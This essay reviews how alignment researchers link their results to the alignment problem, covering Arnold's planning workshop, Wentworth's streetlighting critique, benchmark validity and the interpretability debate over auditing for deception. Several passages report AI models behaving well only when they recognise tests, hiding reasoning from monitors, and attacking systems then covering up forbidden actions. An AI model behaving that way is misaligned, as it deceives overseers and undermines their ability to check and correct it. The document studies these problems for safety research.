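*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Arnold, 2024) describes an exercise from a planning workshop that Raymond Arnold was testing. It used Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules by pushing words around. People normally solve its levels by experimenting, but Arnold asked participants to write out a complete plan before making a move, give a probability for each step, and try to succeed the first time.

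Three junior alignment researchers each did the exercise alone with Arnold. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true, and made a plan that failed. Each then did the same with a second doubtful assumption and a third. All nine predictions were wrong, yet only one participant ever lowered an estimate, to 60%.

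If 70% had been the right figure, the chance of all three people failing their first attempt would have been 0.3³, or about 1 in 37. That suggests overconfidence, but it comes from only three people. Counting all nine failures gives 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000, but that calculation treats the attempts as independent, and repeated attempts by one person at one level are not.

Arnold was most struck by hearing participants say that they wouldn't normally think an assumption likely, and then give it 70%. In a puzzle, some increase is justified. The level must have a solution, so if a player could rule out every other route, the remaining one would have to work. Suppose a player initially gives an assumption a 20% chance of being true, and sees an independent 10% chance that there is another solution they have missed. Since at least one solution must exist, the chance that the assumption is true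 rises to

0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.71

If the chance of missing a solution is 80%, the answer is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.2), or only about 0.24. With these invented numbers, 70% would be a reasonable estimate for someone who correctly believed they had missed almost nothing. The participants' main mistake may have been to underestimate how much they had missed.

An alignment researcher's problem may have no solution within reach. If a plan for aligning AI needs an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, needing it doesn't make it more likely. The same leap is therefore harder to justify in research than in the game.

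Other groups had mixed results. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with other young people, who were also overconfident. Arnold then tried it with a mixture of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of them more pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of success. They expected to be surprised, but were still shaken by how little they had foreseen their errors.

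Arnold notes that the puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, which makes people look worse than they might elsewhere, but that they should also be easier than research because they have solutions, a small world to understand, and clear feedback at the end. The exercise included no comparison group from another profession, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers are especially prone to this mistake.

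In *Alignment is not all you need*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to the lesson some readers drew, that researchers should practise making complete plans. He thinks the better lesson is to avoid situations in which people must solve a complex problem in one attempt. He argues that work can be worth doing before anyone has a complete story about how it will save the world, and that writing such a story too early can create a new blind spot, because planners will commit themselves to the parts of the problem they already understand.

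Arnold agreed that real plans won't run neatly from beginning to end, but thought researchers should still have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts. This position is not far from Vaintrob's. A provisional account with its guesses labeled would meet most of Arnold's demand, and Vaintrob's warning would apply only if people stopped revising it.

### Turning away from a problem with no starting point

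In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who drops his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks these researchers work on easy problems rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

He imagines a researcher, Carol, who wants to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She notices that the AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She can't see where to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

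Carol may justify her work afterwards by saying that the problem would be impossible without her simplifying assumption, that her work will be a useful small step, or that it will help with nearer-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work helps with the hard problem, because the people around her treat it as useful.

Wentworth calls all of these rationalisations, but some of them are briefly stated bridging assumptions. For example, nearer-term AI systems may be able to solve the rest of the problem, and Carol's reasons for believing this don't affect whether it is correct. Wentworth also says that someone who is argued out of one rationalisation will quickly find another. On that account, both Carol's silence and any answer she gave would count as flinching, which makes the theory very hard to test.

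He admits that his case is speculation about what goes on in other people's heads and that they would think him unfair, and he says he isn't trying to show in this post that their work is useless. He cites Arnold's workshop as having apparently reproduced the pattern "very reliably", but the workshop matches only part of it. The participants introduced assumptions and said that the level was impossible without them, but they didn't leave it for an easier one.

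One reviewer of the post called such "armchair psychologizing" their least favourite kind of post on the forum. Other readers' impressions of the field conflict. One had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. Both could be right about the people they know, so neither impression is strong evidence about the whole field.

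A third commenter found that researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and even to change direction, if the critic had read the paper. People who reflexively avoided the hard problem would probably be less receptive.

A simpler explanation is that people haven't thought about what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. Another reader thought this was much more common than flinching. It fits the view of Delin and colleagues that an assumption is usually a possibility someone failed to consider. Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest that such people may not notice the gap, because people overrate their understanding of something until they try to explain it.

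### Feedback on the result alone

Whatever researchers are like, their experiments tell them about the result and not about the link. For a bridging assumption B and an experimental outcome E, Bayes' rule gives

odds of B after seeing E = odds of B before × P(E | B) / P(E | not B)

P(E | B) is the chance of the outcome E if the assumption B is true, and P(E | not B) is the chance of E if B is false. Suppose a detector would do equally well on planted lies whether or not they resemble the lies of a future AI. Then the two chances are equal, so the odds of B stay the same however many planted lies the detector catches.

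That part is arithmetic, but there is little direct evidence for the further claim that success makes people overconfident about the link. Arnold gives an anecdote about a physics puzzle. He tried several approaches, built models, made estimates, and felt he was making progress, but got the wrong answer. His study partner relied more on thought experiments and got it right.

Arnold thinks that people who experiment on current models get tempting feedback that may not apply to superintelligent systems, while theorists working on the hardest parts of the problem get weak feedback or none. He expects researchers to develop decent judgment about their own field through trial and error, but he writes "I think we are guessing" about what makes for good research on preventing an AI catastrophe.

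Researchers can sometimes test the link experimentally. Anthropic checked its training methods on a separate audit, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried lie detectors on new kinds of lie. Shimi describes how the Apollo engineers tested parts under simulated temperature extremes, watched metal sheets warp, and kept changing the designs until they held. Those tests were informative because they reproduced the conditions that mattered in flight. Alignment researchers can reproduce the relevant conditions for some assumptions, such as that a method will work on a somewhat larger model, but not for assumptions about systems that nobody has built.

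Vaintrob is more hopeful about working without a clear link. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists developed a theory of electron orbits that roughly matched experiments, though everyone admitted it didn't make sense. Heisenberg reworked part of it into a much better theory. One reader replied that physics is unusually easy because physicists can get almost unlimited data and check their theories against it. Vaintrob answered that machine learning research has even more of both advantages. That seems right for questions about existing models, so sloppy ideas about how today's models work will probably improve. But data on today's models can't settle whether the improved ideas will also apply to much more capable systems.

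### Funding for visible output

Wentworth thinks selection explains more than flinching does. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a short grant. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some simplified but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding.

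A field can shift toward tractable problems even if nobody avoids thinking about the hard ones. Suppose 100 people start out, half on hard problems and half on tractable ones. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems produce enough results to continue, compared with 80% of those on tractable problems. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the tractable ones, so 94% of those left do tractable work, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. Newcomers will then mostly have supervisors who do tractable work.

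Wentworth suspects that ideas go through a similar selection inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the theory of risk that is easiest to reconcile with building it. *What's the deal with evals* speculates that funders like evaluations, which are tests of AI models, because they can point to something concrete they paid for, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing tangible.

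These mechanisms are plausible, but neither Wentworth nor the post on evaluations gives figures on grants. One could test the idea by having experts rate projects for relevance and checking whether relevance or visible output better predicted how much funding each project received.

Even if visible output does win funding, that may not be a mistake. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A reviewer of his post goes further, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. To see why this could be so, suppose that success on either of two projects would be equally valuable if the project bears on the alignment problem.

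| | Chance that it bears on the problem | Chance of success | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard project | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Tractable project | 10% | 50% | 5% |

With these invented numbers, the tractable project is more than five times as likely to help, even though it probably has no bearing on the problem. A researcher can therefore sensibly choose tractable work with a weak link. But if the chance that the tractable project bears on the problem were below 1.8%, the hard project would be better. Someone who defends a project as tractable therefore still needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to be relevant.

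The AI researcher Leo Gao raised a different objection in the comments. He agreed that most practical alignment work was streetlighting, but thought that dismissing the whole field was a nirvana fallacy, the mistake of rejecting something real because it falls short of a perfect alternative. Work that doesn't appear to address the hard part of a problem can still help to solve it. For example, many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. The networks did have serious faults, but improving them turned out to be a way to make progress on intelligence.

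Wentworth replied that he objected to which alignment work became popular, not just to the amount of bad work. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale.

The history shows that partial progress can be valuable, but it is little evidence that any particular partial result is. Gao himself thinks that at least 90% of the papers at a leading AI conference contribute nothing to general AI. The field's successes are also easier to identify in hindsight than in advance.

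### What reviewers accept and readers add

A paper with a missing link still has to get past reviewers. The best data on what reviewers accept come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of tests for language models. It examines construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what a test is supposed to measure. For example, if a benchmark uses a set of questions to measure "harmlessness", the claim that a good score shows harmlessness is a bridging assumption unless the researchers have tested it.

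Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded what its authors said it measured, which tasks and scoring method it used, and how its authors supported their conclusions.

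| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the thing it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the papers, 78.2% defined their target, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Nearly half of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

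All these papers passed review at a leading conference, so reviewers evidently do not insist on an argument for validity. But Bean and colleagues did not study rejected papers or reviewers' comments, so we can't tell whether reviewers rejected many papers with worse arguments or hardly considered validity. The omissions also don't show that the benchmarks are invalid, since some authors may have left out reasons they expected specialists to know.

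The figures also apply only loosely to AI safety. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers, though Bean and colleagues say that what these aim to measure is often contested. The sample leaves out tests that AI companies released without formal review. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A valid test of today's models may also not be valid for later ones.

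When a paper doesn't supply the link, its readers can supply it themselves. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. The difficulty arises when someone takes a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, Bean and colleagues recommend that the benchmark's creators discuss how performance on them relates to logical reasoning.

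The name of a safety test can lead readers to take a similar step. A reader who already believes that deception is the main danger may assume, without being told, that a paper on "deception detection" is relevant. That reader may well be right, but the name is not enough to show it, because Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same label often rank models differently. Bean and colleagues studied papers, not readers, so we can only guess how often readers make this assumption. Researchers could find out by describing the same experiment to one group as detecting deception and to another as detecting a trained response, then asking each group how much it would help with future AI.

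### Caveats that nobody takes up

Many authors mention the gap, usually by writing that their method may not transfer to more capable systems. But nobody has to find out whether the method transfers, and everyone can reasonably leave the matter there. The author has been honest, the reviewer has no false claim to object to, and a reader who wants to use the method can assume that someone else is working on the question.

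Two of the replies Wentworth imagines Carol giving work this way. When she says that her work is one useful part of a larger solution, she leaves the rest to other people. One commenter on his post, who often heard this reply from researchers, pointed out that it is a demanding claim. A part has to fit the whole, and it is hard to design one that fits when nobody knows what the whole will look like. Carol also says that future AI systems will do the rest, which leaves the job to machines that do not yet exist.

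None of these writers counted how often anyone follows up a caveat, and some caveats have led to valuable work. Anthropic warned that its probes for sleeper agents might depend on how it had planted the bad behaviour, and other teams later tested detectors on more varied lies. Burns and colleagues listed two ways a small model differs from a human supervisor and began to test one in the same paper. Both caveats specified a difference that researchers could vary in an experiment. The usual caveat about more capable systems does not, so another team would have to work out what might fail before it could begin.

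## What happened when interpretability researchers wrote down their theories of impact?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network works by examining its activations and weights, not just its answers. The most ambitious call their work mechanistic interpretability and want to recover the whole algorithm that a network has learned. Since 2022, interpretability researchers have written out how their work might reduce the risk from AI, publicly criticized each other's accounts, and changed what they work on. This is probably the best-documented case of researchers trying to state the assumptions that link their results to the alignment problem.

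### A list of nineteen theories

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022), then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for the value of interpretability research. He spent one to three hours on the post and called his thoughts scattered and early. The list now has 20 entries, most of them a sentence or two long. In one, he wonders whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since understanding AI systems would almost certainly help.

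A small discussion group then rated each theory out of ten. The top-rated theory was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model misbehaves. Auditing for deception came second, predicting future systems better came seventh, and helping rival developers trust each other came last. Nanda warned that the ratings were off the cuff.

Entries this short name a benefit and skip most of the steps. Auditing for deception, for example, means looking inside a trained model to find out whether it is deceiving its developers. For that to work, at least five things must be true:

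1. The deception leaves a trace inside the model at the time of the audit.
2. Researchers can recognise the trace, although they may never have seen a genuine case.
3. They look in the right places.
4. Training has not taught the model to hide the trace.
5. The developer repairs or holds back a model that fails.

Nanda thought examining random parts of the model might be enough to detect deception. If a fraction s of a model's parts is involved in the deception, the chance that a random sample of n parts includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If one part in 10,000 is involved, a sample of 1,000 parts has about a 10% chance of including one, and it takes about 30,000 parts to reach 95%. Random inspection is therefore promising only if deception involves much of the network or researchers can automate the inspection.

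Using interpretability to better predict models' abilities requires other steps. Nanda hoped that interpretability would reveal principles, rather like scientific laws, that continue to hold as models grow. His example was induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They form abruptly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities suddenly. For such findings to improve forecasts, the same mechanisms would have to appear in larger models, and researchers would have to find them before the abilities became obvious. The forecasts would also have to be better than those made by extending the trend in past test scores.

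Another theory was to use an interpretability tool during training, so that the model loses reward when the tool detects deceptive thinking. This works only if the tool can't be fooled, or if fooling it is hard enough that training favours honesty. Nanda doubted that a tool would keep working when models were trained against it, and preferred to audit the finished model. He argued that such a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented, so it would not know how to hide them, just as a person whose mind aliens were reading would not know how to hide a thought from their instruments.

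Others in the group held the opposite view. They thought a clever model might learn to act on misaligned plans without any deceptive thought at the time, and so pass an audit. They also thought that using the tool during training might remove deception while it was still clumsy, before it could become sophisticated. The choice between the two theories depends partly on whether sophisticated deception has to begin as clumsy deception. Researchers could study that question, which is much more specific than whether interpretability helps.

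*Impact stories for model internals* (2023) describes an exercise from a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023. The organiser prepared a list of impact stories, 11 in the published version. Participants picked the ones that most excited them, then discussed what success would look like for a few of these and how each might fail. The write-up adds three questions to ask of any story: how much human understanding it needs, how complete the analysis must be, and whether other methods could do the same job.

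The question about completeness matters a good deal for audits. Even a rough method can reveal a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the developer has little evidence that none exists.

Participants were keenest on auditing, removing unwanted knowledge from models, extracting knowledge that models don't report, and general scientific understanding. They also liked mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags answers that a model reached in an unusual way, even if nobody can explain what the model did. The organiser was surprised by how varied their motives were. People doing similar work relied on different links, so evidence against one link would give only some of them a reason to stop.

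### Segerie's case against two of the theories

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses and regretted steering so many students towards interpretability, criticised nearly every entry on Nanda's list. He thought that for almost any safety purpose, a method that didn't use interpretability would probably work better. He also wanted people to weigh the possible harms of each theory, since understanding networks could help companies build more powerful ones. And he thought interpretability was taking too much effort away from other work. At one training programme that June, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability.

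His argument against auditing for deception can be set out in six steps:

1. Researchers can explain only fragments of a model's behaviour. A celebrated analysis showed how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word in a sentence, but not why it considered those names at all.
2. Even a full inventory of the parts would not reveal danger, because danger comes from how parts combine and what the model does in the world. A part that responds to guns may only help the model to recognise them.
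3. A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during the audit. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle.
4. Training a model against an interpretability tool favours thoughts that the tool can't read.
5. Other methods are easier. To plan anything as complex as a takeover, the first models near human level would have to write out much of their reasoning, and people could read that.
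6. Interpretability is therefore unlikely to be what catches a deceptive model.

The factory-robot point is the most damaging, because it implies that an audit may have nothing to find. An auditor could respond by examining the model in staged situations where deception would benefit it, provided that the model couldn't distinguish them from real ones. The point about training is a weaker objection to Nanda, who wanted to keep the tool out of training. But a developer that retrains a model until it passes an audit applies a weaker form of the same pressure.

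The claim about written reasoning was a forecast. Segerie assigned about a 60% probability to a set of similar hypotheses, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, assigned 20%. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone needed interpretability came from that difference.

Segerie disputed the theory that interpretability would improve prediction, beginning with Nanda's own example. Researchers had discovered the sudden gain in ability by measuring the model's errors during training and asking it to copy random sequences. Interpretability work then showed that induction heads formed at the same time. He argued that people had also observed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data abruptly learns the general rule, before they explained it. He asked for counterexamples. He also thought there were easier ways to forecast. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell,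 but two months later its rival Imagen could, so following new releases would have been more informative than studying DALL-E 2's internals.

This shows that interpretability had not yet predicted much, but explanations could still help with prediction. Someone who knows why an ability appeared may have a better idea of whether it will appear in a different kind of model. The spelling example also concerns what models can do, but alignment researchers often want to know what a model will choose to do, and new releases are less reliable evidence of that.

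In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a measurable standard. He thought that to compete with simpler ways of detecting deception, mechanistic interpretability would have to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, probably accounting for well over 99% of its performance. He estimated that a well-known explanation of how an image model detects curves accounted for about 50%, and the researchers had picked an easy part. His comment was more useful than another entry on the list because he defined success and estimated how far away it was.

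### The defence from basic science

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, because breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have described beforehand. People could hardly have listed the applications of electricity before they knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. He also thought alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and should spend more of it looking for questions on which they can get useful feedback.

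The history shows that a rule requiring every project to state its uses would have excluded some very valuable work. But Galileo and electricity are well known because they succeeded, so to estimate how often open-ended research succeeds, one would also have to count the programmes that looked equally deep and produced little. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image model supposedly relied on, may be an example from interpretability. They were also meant to help people understand models, but Segerie cites later tests in which most such methods proved misleading.

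On its own, the argument from unforeseeable uses would support work on both saliency maps and induction heads. A funder couldn't use it to decide when to stop, or whether a field should have 20 researchers or 2,000. Ngo himself thought that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, but that comparative judgement doesn't follow from the argument. And if nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, nobody can foresee whether those uses will make AI safer or more dangerous. When Ngo made a similar case in 2025, a commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that people were now worried about.

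The strongest part of Ngo's reply is his requirement of useful feedback, which does rule out some research. But he doesn't specify what the feedback has to be about. A researcher who can't list a theory's uses can usually still say what it predicts, so an experiment can provide evidence against it.

Nanda later reviewed his own post and largely agreed with Ngo and with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had defended interpretability as a way to create tools for other alignment methods. Nanda was unsure how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day, but he thought it better to have several in mind than to reason backwards from one fragile chain.

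Having several theories of impact helps less when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But auditing a finished model, auditing it during training and helping regulators inspect it all require accurate interpretability tools. Suppose all five theories need such tools, the tools have a 40% chance of existing, and each theory has an independent 50% chance of working if they do. Each theory still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 39%. Adding more theories that need the same tools cannot raise it above 40%.

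### The test of sparse autoencoders

In late 2023 much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers hoped to break a model's activations down into cleaner pieces, called features, that each stood for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. In a common version, training minimises

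loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the original set of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt set, so the first term measures the error between them. Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature and is zero or positive. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), with Nanda as first author, describes how the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. The team found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would let people do. The team had taken up the method to make models easier to understand, but in the first six months they learned little about whether it would.

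They learned much more from a specific prediction. If features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should rely on the right concept, and so handle unfamiliar examples better than an ordinary probe. In March 2025 the team published a test of this prediction on recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes did better, and autoencoders trained specially on chat data closed only about half the gap. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from models had also gone poorly, and the team cut back its research on autoencoders.

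The prediction was a bridging assumption between tidy features and useful detectors, and it was mostly false. Reducing reconstruction error could not have exposed the mistake, just as counting heartbeats could not expose the one behind the CAST trial. The probes that performed better also read the model's internals, so the result does not count against that approach. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The team considered them powerful for this because they had helped reveal a model's hidden goal and signs that models plan ahead.

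### Proxy tasks as a remedy

In December 2025 the same team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Each project would now have a "North Star", a stepping stone towards safe advanced AI, and a proxy task to measure progress using today's models. Researchers could instead follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but would then look for a task to test what they had found.

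The team's leading example came from Anthropic. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

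The reasoning in this example is that developers need to stop models from behaving differently in tests so that they can tell whether future models are aligned, and they can practise on a current model that already does this. Google DeepMind recommends deciding whether a proxy task is good enough by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the North Star. This is close to asking whether the result would be more likely if the bridging assumption were true than if it were false.

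A result on a proxy task still depends on assumptions that link it to the alignment problem. For the Sonnet result to help with future models, the extra misbehaviour must be something the model was holding back rather than a side effect of disturbing its activations. The team calls this a core difficulty. Future models must also represent their awareness of tests in a way that researchers can find and subtract, and they must not notice the interference. Asking the recommended question can't expose a problem that nobody has thought of. For example, a researcher in 2023 might have sincerely believed that better reconstruction was progress.

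Google DeepMind accepts that a team can optimise for a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to replace the proxy when it does. This seems the most important part of the method, because without it a proxy task is no more informative than any other toy setting.

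Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The same doubt applies here as to planted lies, but the colleagues could fail even if their explanation looked convincing.

### Objections to working from a stated theory

Ngo objected to the new approach more strongly than he had to Segerie. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, then trying to predict it before they had invented the theories, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. He feared that a generation of safety researchers had stopped aiming at anything that could solve misalignment, though he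 thought this work was more principled than much of the rest of the field.

One reply was that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk without a deep theory of intelligence. Google DeepMind's team conceded that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and wanted some of the field to pursue it. But the team argued that the next researcher to join would probably do more good on a grounded project, because curiosity-driven work already attracts too many people. That position is reasonable, but it depends on how many people should do curiosity-driven work, and neither side offered an estimate.

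The Sonnet result gives each side some support. The team that produced it prefers to explore freely until it understands what is going on, and finds tasks useful mainly as a final check. None of the 20 entries on Nanda's list mentions suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, although auditing is close. The workshop's list included editing a model's internals to change its behaviour, but not for this purpose. So the skill had a use that the lists missed, much as Ngo would have expected. But researchers recognised the use only because a practical problem arose and they could measure whether they had solved it.

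### Where the field stands in late 2026

Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

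Segerie forecast that people could read a model's reasoning instead of its internals, but his argument has become weaker as models have improved. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that tools for reading activations have become more urgent. Segerie may still have been right about the models of 2023, and written reasoning remains useful.

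Auditing with interpretability has also made more progress than he expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, the agents did better with the tool than without it.

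This is good evidence against Segerie's view that other methods would nearly always do better, though the benchmark's misaligned models are planted cases too.

Interpretability researchers now compare their methods with simpler ones more often. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons could serve as ready-made safety tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Readers can tell from these comparisons when neurons would be worth using, which was hard to tell from the reconstruction scores of 2024.

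*Reverse engineering*, a page in an outside review of AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on the ambitious programme. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are much tidier than most researchers had assumed. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of the neurons in Cammarata's audit of one open model had one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds widely, understanding a whole network may be far more feasible than it seemed when Google DeepMind changed course, though Africa calls the most optimistic version of this argument highly speculative. Segerie's second step would remain, because a complete list of parts would not by itself show which combinations are dangerous.

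### What changed the researchers' minds

Experimental results and more capable models probably did more to redirect the field than the written theories. Segerie published his attack just before the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders began, and Google DeepMind still spent much of the following year on them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, left interpretability out of a list of safety problems in 2021 and commented in 2025 that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team could have changed course much earlier if argument had been enough to persuade them.

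The Google DeepMind team gives two main reasons for the change: slow progress on reverse engineering and the arrival of models with more interesting behaviour to study. It doubts that it could have confidently given up on sparse autoencoders without testing them on tasks. Lindsey likewise cites what recent models have done and how hard they have become to monitor, rather than a flaw found in an earlier theory of impact.

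Writing down a theory of impact helped most when the theory was narrow. The favourite on Nanda's list was that interpretability would speed up alignment research, and no experiment on harmful prompts could have refuted that. The team turned a general hope into a testable prediction, that sparse features would make more robust classifiers. This was much less inspiring, but one experiment could count heavily against it.

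The earlier debate may also have prepared people to act on those results. In his 2023 reply to Segerie, Shah wrote that practical tasks keep researchers honest, because someone who doesn't understand a model will fail at them. The Google DeepMind team later thanked him for being right about many of these points well before the team was, and credited several other critics of the field. Its members were explaining their own decision after the fact, so they may have remembered the arguments that fitted it best. We can't know whether the same test would have taken longer or persuaded fewer people without the debate.

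## How can the missing argument be written out so that others can check it?

Interpretability researchers wrote their theories of impact in whatever form they liked, often in a sentence or two. Several established formats require authors to write down more of the argument, but each still lets them omit some parts.

One format comes from the evaluation of social programmes. Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) discusses theory-based evaluation for large community projects serving American children and families. Evaluators write down the steps by which a programme should work and collect evidence on each step as well as on the final outcome. For example, a scheme that teaches job skills to unemployed teenagers will work only if they attend, learn the skills, and live near employers who are hiring. If they learn the skills but still can't find work, evaluators can check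 whether nearby employers are hiring.

An author can still choose how finely to divide the steps, and may present evidence that doesn't match them. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations and found that their authors didn't always explain how the data related to the programme's theory. Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation* later described the use of such theories as commonplace but often simplistic.

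In 2021, Evan Hubinger proposed the training story, a format for explaining why a way of training a model should produce a safe one. It starts with a training goal, which describes the kind of algorithm the model should end up running and why that would be good. A training rationale then gives the reason to expect this algorithm and not another that fits the training data equally well. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever human raters judge its answer to be true. The model could earn the same reward by reporting what it believes or by predicting what the raters believe, so the rationale has to explain why training would favour honesty. The format is less suited to a team that has built a detector, because the team isn't proposing a way to train a model.

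*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, that researchers fill in about their own papers. They explain how their work should reduce existential risks (x-risks), which are risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They also describe which failures the work affects directly or indirectly, and how it might do harm by speeding up AI progress. They tick a box if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, but they don't have to state or justify those assumptions.

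Hendrycks and Mazeika deliberately don't require a direct link from a paper to a disaster it would prevent. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and they think that demanding a single causal chain would exclude work that helps indirectly, such as making safety features cheaper. That is a good reason not to demand one, but indirect benefits also depend on assumptions that an author can write down. For example, a cheaper safety feature will help only if cost was what stopped companies from using it.

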